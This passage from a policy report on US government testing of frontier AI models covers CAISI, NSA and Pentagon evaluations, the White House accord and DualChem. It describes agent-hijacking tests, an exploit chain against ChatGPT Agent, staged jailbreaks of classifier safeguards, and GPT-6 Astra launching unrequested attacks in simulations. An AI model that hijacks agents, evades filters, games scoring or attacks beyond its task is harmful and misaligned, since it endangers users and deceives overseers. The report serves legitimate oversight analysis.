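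A test provider therefore has to write hacking tasks that are realistic enough to be informative, and keep a capable model inside the practice network while it attempts them. These are different skills, and a firm can be good at the first and poor at the second. In AISI's tests of Astra, the model also attacked targets outside its task, but every target was part of the simulation, so no real organization was harmed.

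A failure of isolation also distorts the test results. If an agent learns from outside how the scoring works, its score no longer reflects only its ability to do the task, and testers who look only at the score may miss this. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

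Responsibility can become unclear when an outside firm runs the test, because the developer supplies the model and the firm builds the practice network. A client can settle this in the contract by naming who monitors each run and who can stop it. This is especially important for government work, where a tester may connect a model with reduced safeguards to a copy of a military network.

### Testers hired by the Pentagon

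In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way of testing language models for military use. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024), defense staff would help write questions and good answers for tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, which record what went well and badly in an operation. Several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military.

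Scale would keep these questions in a "holdout" dataset that developers could not use in training. Otherwise, a model might score well by remembering the answers. Marking would still be difficult, because a language model can give five answers that are all broadly accurate but differ in meaning. Scale therefore planned to combine benchmark scores with feedback from users.

Scale AI would then use the questions to test existing models and write a short model card for each, explaining where it performed well and how to measure its performance. Officials wanted to automate much of this to get a quick baseline for every new model. Eventually, the models would alert the CDAO when they strayed from the subjects Scale had tested them on. Scale said the results would help identify models that were "ready to support military applications", so officials could have used them in deciding what to buy.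 Its press release added that Scale would integrate the tests into its own testing platform, which could have made the Pentagon dependent on the company to run them.

Scale did not disclose the price (Demarest, 2024). It is unclear whether Scale finished the framework or whether the CDAO uses it. The one-year contract should have ended before the CDAO signed its agreements with the four developers in mid-2025. The official who answered DefenseScoop's question about vetting that summer did not mention a framework, but may have had reasons not to discuss it.

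Scale's commercial relationship with the Pentagon has grown since then. It already had a purchasing agreement worth nearly $250 million, won in 2022, and in September 2025 the CDAO signed another with a ceiling of $100 million. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment to provide data ready for use in AI, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). GovCon Wire says the deal built on a series of prototype agreements between Scale and the CDAO, but this does not establish that the testing framework was one of them.

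The CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. According to Scale's own announcement, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), any part of the department can now order the company's products without a new competition, and the CDAO pays some of the cost. One product lets officials adapt, test and deploy language models on classified networks, so a military office can test a model with Scale's software before using it. The office would presumably receive the results itself and decide whether to act on them.

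The agreement also covers Donovan, Scale's decision-making software for military and intelligence staff, so Scale sells the Pentagon both products that use generative AI and tools for testing it. Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, reports that Scale also works on Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning, and on the Golden Dome missile-defense system. Meta, which develops its own models, owns 49 percent of Scale, and Scale's partners in 2024 included OpenAI and Microsoft. These interests are a good reason for the Pentagon to have someone else check Scale's tests, though they do not show that any of the tests were biased.

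The Pentagon has paid for academic work on the same problem. Its operational-testing and research offices funded all or part of the research in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025). *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, describes the CDAO's benchmarking as pilot programs led by vendors. It recommends standard safety thresholds for purchases, a shared repository of benchmarks and red-teaming before deployment.

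### Crowdsourced red-teaming

The CDAO has also tried recruiting large groups of people to look for faults. It held its first exercise in spring 2024 and offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. It ran the next one with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, and announced the results in January 2025.

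More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health-care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared how three well-known language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice as a chatbot. The participants were volunteers, and they invented realistic cases so that no patient's records were at risk. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), they reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Some of the biases concerned patients' demographics, but the Pentagon shared few other details.

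The exercise came closer to an operational test than most red-teaming does, because the participants knew the work the models might do. But the published total of 800 findings is hard to interpret without the number of conversations that produced them, their severity or a breakdown across the three models, none of which accompanied it. The CDAO hid the models' names to prevent bias, which is good practice during a test. It also declined to name them afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came from the companies that later won the $200 million agreements.

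The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Both could have influenced later purchases, but the published plans did not include a minimum score for the Pentagon to buy a model.

None of these published findings is about a named government version. The medical exercise ended before Claude Gov, Gemini for Government or Grok for Government existed. Irregular's published scores are for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, not for ChatGPT Mil. A commercial firm may have tested a government version privately, and a defense office could have used Scale's software to test one on a classified network without publishing the results.

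### DualChem

Scale's work with CAISI has produced a public result. In February 2025 the two announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which allows a federal laboratory and a company to do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot legally pay its partner. Scale asked which national-security subject to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

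Scale and CAISSI released DualChem, their first benchmark, on 28 October 2026. Experts selected its 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. A chemist could use the same process to make a useful or a dangerous material.

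Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The models' estimates of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often when the reverse was true. She was most surprised that the results did not show this pattern. Answering an ambiguous question is not necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask about chemistry have ordinary reasons. The more worrying finding is that a model's assessment of the danger seems to have little effect on whether it answers. A developer could therefore train a model to recognize dangerous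 questions better without making it any more likely to refuse them.

The accuracy scores are harder to translate into risk. Sehwag said the team wanted to study "uplift", the help a novice gets from a model beyond what that person already knows. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring how much risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A score of 67 percent does not measure that added risk, because it lacks the kind of comparison that Anthropic found missing from the GAO's tests. A novice might also fail in the laboratory even with a correct answer.

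Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on those questions without getting better at the subject. Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy in this respect, but it also makes the questions harder for outsiders to check.

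CAISI can use the benchmark in its own evaluations, but a poor score does not block a purchase. Fenkell said the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. He also offered to build similar tests "over and over again across any domains that they care about". Scale therefore has a commercial interest in the government wanting more benchmarks, though it gets no government money for this one under the research agreement.

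### The audits in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and promises an outside check on every signatory.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work. The company also works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives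 the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. Each company would therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Companies listed on US stock exchanges do this too, but their financial auditors follow common standards, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors' work. Under the accord, the signatories will meet to establish safety standards, so the audited companies will help decide what good practice is.

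The quoted text lists only the board committee as a recipient of the audit reports, not CAISI, the Pentagon or the public. A military customer could ask for a copy as a condition of buying, but has no right to one under the accord.

The audits also have a narrower purpose than a capability evaluation. An auditor would assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls if they worked as designed. But an audit could reveal problems that a test of the model would miss, such as a monitoring team that ignores its own alerts. Better checks of this kind might have prevented some of the isolation failures earlier in the year.

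The quoted text does not mention government versions, but the promise to monitor deployed models could cover them, since Claude Gov is an Anthropic model. In practice, an auditor would need security clearances to inspect classified use. Anthropic also says it cannot monitor its models on contractors' air-gapped systems, so an auditor would have no monitoring to assess there.

Of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord, as did SpaceX's xAI. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection did not. Reflection's absence may matter most for testing, because the start-up had no public models when the Pentagon chose it.

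The accord acknowledges that it may later make sense to write these steps into law. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises, according to the Associated Press. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, told the news agency that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

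## Testing by the Commerce Department's AI center

The Commerce Department runs CAISI through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory that has worked on measurement and standards for more than a century. CAISI measures what AI models can do and how easily people can misuse or attack them. It leaves decisions about releasing or buying a model to companies and other agencies.

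The June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the tasks of the center, CAISI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for backdoors and other covert behavior. The tasks do not include approving models for release or purchase.

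Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore promotes the companies whose models it tests. It also depends on their goodwill, because a developer that disliked its findings could stop supplying models.

### The agreements with developers

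Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. Each company promised access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

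Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with testing agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes them as building on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with all four winners of the Pentagon's $200 million awards, though xAI's agreement came almost ten months after its award. It is unclear whether CAISI had tested any xAI model before the agreement.

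The May agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI's mandate is to lead the unclassified work, so this provision mainly helps it work with agencies that hold classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409 separately provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that early reactions from industry groups were supportive. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". The companies have good reason to prefer this arrangement to a licensing system, in which a regulator could block a model's release.

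The administration has not disclosed the detailed terms of CAISI's memoranda with developers, but a slide presentation by NIST (2026) lists what they provide. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release. It shares its results confidentially with the company, so that the company can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their methods. The company also waives its terms of service, which allows CAISI to jailbreak the model and probe it for security flaws, whereas the GAO's investigators had no such waiver.

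### How an evaluation works

A pre-release evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI the model. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST.

CAISI then runs automated evaluations of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. In national-security evaluations, it looks for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes. It also tests how well agents withstand attacks.

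CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that it can call on for national-security tests. It takes a weapons specialist, not just a computer scientist, to judge whether a model's answers to chemistry questions would help someone make a weapon. The taskforce was established in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members contribute expertise and technical infrastructure, and they jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. The taskforce also covers areas beyond the three risks Lutnick named, including nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

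The first members included the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Pentagon joined through both the CDAO and the NSA. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies.

The CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements with the four developers, is a member of the taskforce. NIST says one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space". The Pentagon's buyers therefore have a way to learn what CAISI has found, even though the public does not. But there is no public record of the CDAO using a CAISI finding to choose, reject or restrict a model.

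CAISI has put particular effort into testing for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. It built an imitation of Google's Workspace office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Testers can try to turn an agent against its user as it works with these files, without putting any real person's data at risk.

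It also built an automated red-teaming system that uses an evolutionary method to find successful attacks, keeping those that work best, varying them and trying again. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST built it because fixed security benchmarks, which test a set list of attacks, often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who refine their attacks against it.

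The developer receives the results, and other agencies may receive them through the taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST has not listed the evaluations or said how long they took, so the total could include both quick automated benchmark runs and weeks of expert red-teaming.

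### The joint tests of 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described security work they had done with CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI. The two companies had asked for help with different problems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI received early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

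At first the testers thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. They then combined these familiar kinds of software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Separate software and model testing teams could easily have missed this. The software testers might have dismissed the flaws as unusable, and the model testers would have had little reason to look for them. A military agent connected to databases and mapping tools also needs its software and model tested together. A customer on an isolated network could not count on such a quick repair.

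According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to detect and prevent jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so the testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine it to get past successively stronger defenses. They also received design documents, descriptions of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to detection.

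The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Some were universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but in one case it redesigned the safeguards because a patch for that attack would have left similar ones possible. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took.

Real attackers would not have had this much help. OpenAI even switched off account bans for AISI's testers while they worked on its biological safeguards. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses but overstate how easily an outsider could exploit them. The GAO's tests are a better guide to that.

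Nearly all of these details come from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work in three paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' posts, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic does not separate CAISI's findings from AISI's. A company is also unlikely to publicize a weakness it could not fix, so the two posts are better evidence that the testing can work than that it usually does.

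### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has published much more about its tests of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan recommends such evaluations, including checks for Chinese Communist Party talking points. An earlier NIST report includes scores for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's ability and its agreement with the party.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

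| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
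| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All nine benchmarks | Estimated overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek had reported that its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model nearly matched its American rivals in science and mathematics but did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. It may have learned the style or content of the public tests, the "overfitting" that Scale AI's Max Fenkell warned about. The leading models also score above 90 percent on several of the public tests, which leaves little room for differences in ability to show.

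To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50 percent chance of solving, Opus 4.6, with 199 more points, would succeed about 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5, with 460 more, about 93 percent.

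DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but did far worse at hacking, so the overall figure of "eight months behind" would be a poor guide for a buyer who cares about only one of these subjects. CAISI also gave each field equal weight, so hacking, with only one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, with three. CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the 285 exercises.

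The report contains one finding in DeepSeek's favor, which CAISI might have preferred to leave out given its mandate to promote American AI. The model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

Senator Warren asked the Pentagon in July how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. CAISI's method could partly answer that question, because CAISI gives competing models the same tests and checks a developer's claims using questions the developer has not seen. However, none of the nine benchmarks tests military planning or intelligence analysis. The evaluation also did not cover the models' safeguards or their knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

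### CAISI's part in government purchases

No public rule appears to stop the Pentagon from buying a model that CAISI has never tested, or one that did badly in its tests. CAISI has not published a minimum score for government purchases. It does not grant security authorizations, and its mandate does not include monitoring how military staff use a model.

CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government or Grok for Government, though it may have tested one privately. The provision for classified testing does not show whether it has, because evaluators can also test an ordinary commercial model in a classified setting when the questions are secret.

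CAISI is more directly involved in civilian purchasing. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), under which it will support evaluations on USAi, the GSA's platform for agencies to try out and adopt generative AI (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). By June, more than 25 agencies were using USAi, and the GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, 2026).

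CAISI provides tools and advice on evaluating models, choosing benchmarks and interpreting scores. GSA says CAISI also helps it run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. For example, an agency might give a model a sample of its own correspondence and have the staff who normally handle the letters judge the drafts. Such tests are closer to operational testing than anything in the DeepSeek evaluation.

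The two agencies are also preparing guidelines and checklists for other parts of the government, including tools to measure a model's performance after deployment. Neither agency's announcement gives CAISI the power to approve a model, so a department could follow the checklist, get a poor result and buy the product anyway. The Pentagon could use the same materials for GenAI.mil, but it is not known to have done so.

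### Money, leadership and independence

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The Pentagon may spend 20 times CAISI's annual budget under a single one of its 2025 agreements. CAISI can do more than its budget alone would allow because other agencies lend it experts and facilities through the taskforce, but those experts also have other work.

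The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. NIST named Fall as director when it announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and the center has lost other staff.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark released in October, is only a partial exception, because Scale AI announced it and tested the models. CAISI may still be evaluating as many models as before and sharing the results privately. Agencies in the taskforce could benefit from that work, but Congress and outside researchers cannot judge its quality.

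AISI, by contrast, published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. In simulations, the model completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor. A Pentagon official considering Astra as an agent could use this finding to decide which systems to let it access, and could ask whether the military version has the cyber filters that were off in the tests. CAISI may have similar results, since it has an agreement with OpenAI, but it has not published any.

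Even with more money, AISI still depends on developers, as its incomplete testing of GPT-5.5 showed. Its findings also cannot stop an American agency from buying a model.

Two former US officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work.

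Others argue that working more closely with the president's staff could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, since CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director. If it found a serious danger shortly before a release, the developer would probably take a call from the White House more seriously than one from NIST. But CAISI could also lose independence. The administration would receive its findings while also running the Pentagon, and might not welcome a bad result for a model the Pentagon had already bought. Outsiders would be more likely to notice any interference if CAISI published its results.

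The White House has also set up its own body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a national-security matter calling for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Michael's membership could help the group understand what the military needs from a model, but it also gives a senior official at the Pentagon, a major customer, a role in overseeing its suppliers.

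On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to have the internal teams and external auditors in place by 31 December and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January. CNA does not mention any role for CAISI in setting the standards or checking the auditors' work.

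## Classified testing by the NSA and the nuclear agency

CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, but testers cannot ask a model some of the most serious questions in an unclassified setting. The NSA leads classified testing of cyber skills, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tests models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Neither agency appears to have published results for a named model.

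### Why some tests are secret

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Larch, the hypothetical model, could help someone design a nuclear warhead. A good question would concern a problem that real designers had to solve, so a foreign weapons program would learn where to look from the question itself. To mark Larch's answer, the tester also needs the correct one, which is a state secret. The result could be revealing too, because if the agency announced that Larch had answered correctly, anyone with access to Larch could ask the same question and trust the reply.

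US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside the government. Developers therefore cannot fully test models on this subject by themselves. OpenAI used no classified information when it tested its o1 model, and wrote in the December 2024 system card that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA.

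The most informative cybersecurity test might be to have a model find a software flaw that the NSA knows about but the software's maker does not, because the model could not have read the solution in its training data. But publishing the test would reveal the flaw to attackers. The pass mark is also sensitive, because it would indicate what level of attack the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

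Testing with classified questions also requires running the model on a classified system, because a question typed into a commercial chatbot passes through the company's servers. If the developer isn't allowed to see the questions, it can't point out faulty ones.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favor on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 of the order covers the testing of frontier models.

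Trump gave the task to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defense agency. They had 60 days, until 1 August. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is only consulted.

Under section 3(a), the three agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The benchmark does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result.

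The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials, but it is unclear which determination this means. Read literally, the sentence has the director set the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides when to share the assessments. Under the broadest reading, the director would set the threshold, apply it and control who learns the result.

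Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. A trusted partner might be an electricity company that uses the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own network.

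The order sets the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may itself come some time before public release. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer the government a week. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that important developers may decline to take part.

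Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. A developer can therefore refuse early access, but as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, it cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, because the NSA can obtain and test a model like any other customer once it is on sale.

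The order does not forbid agencies from buying a covered model. In section 2, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to such models, where appropriate, for cyber defense. A high score on the NSA's benchmark can therefore make a model more attractive to the government.

### What existed after the deadline

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is unclassified, although the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified.

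Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (4 August 2026).

| Subject | Text of the order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
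|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Reviewers | NSA director, consulting other officials | Officials from several offices |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees have access |
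| Version to submit | Models "under development" may qualify | As close to the public release as possible |

The preference for nearly finished models makes sense for testing, because an evaluation of an early version can become outdated before the launch. But testing this late leaves the developer little time to fix any serious problems the government finds. The review would also not cover any later training for a government version.

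The companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that they were essentially relying on memory, and still did not know how to submit a model, who would review it or what exactly the framework covered. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The White House said it was still working with industry on implementation.

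Secrecy could also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

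It is unclear which companies take part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and Microsoft attended the August meeting, but neither shows that a company supplied a model. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating or that any company had supplied a model through it. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to separate promises, so their signatures are not evidence of participation either.

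### The exclusion of open models

The program excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. At least one potential military supplier plans to build such models: Reflection, one of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks. If it does, the NSA may not see them through this program before their release.

The White House told developers about the exclusion on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, appeared with Reflection's chief executive to promote American open-source AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) points out that this raises questions about how the administration will assess the security of technology it wants the world to use. A review before release would be especially valuable for open models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights or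 force users to keep a filter on.

The government can, however, test an open model after release without the developer's cooperation. It can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on its own classified computers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, and the Pentagon could do the same with Reflection's models before buying them. The voluntary American framework "was never going to be the right tool" for examining Chinese models, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

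### How voluntary the access is

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because of what the government did to two companies in June. Conner is responsible for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank that published the piece.

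On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it changed the plan at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release.

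These events are good evidence that the government can delay a release in practice, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not yet exist. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government has since lifted the restrictions that affected access. Even so, a developer deciding whether to cooperate with the NSA will remember what happened to Anthropic, particularly if it also wants to sell to the Pentagon.

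Similar criticism comes from people with different politics. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The law firm Ropes & Gray more cautiously advises clients that voluntary programs with many participants tend to become expected practice, and that companies may not know in advance whether a model will pass a classified threshold.

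The export controls also caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5 temporarily. An agency that depends on a company's hosted model can lose access to it because of another department's decision, no matter how well the model did in its tests.

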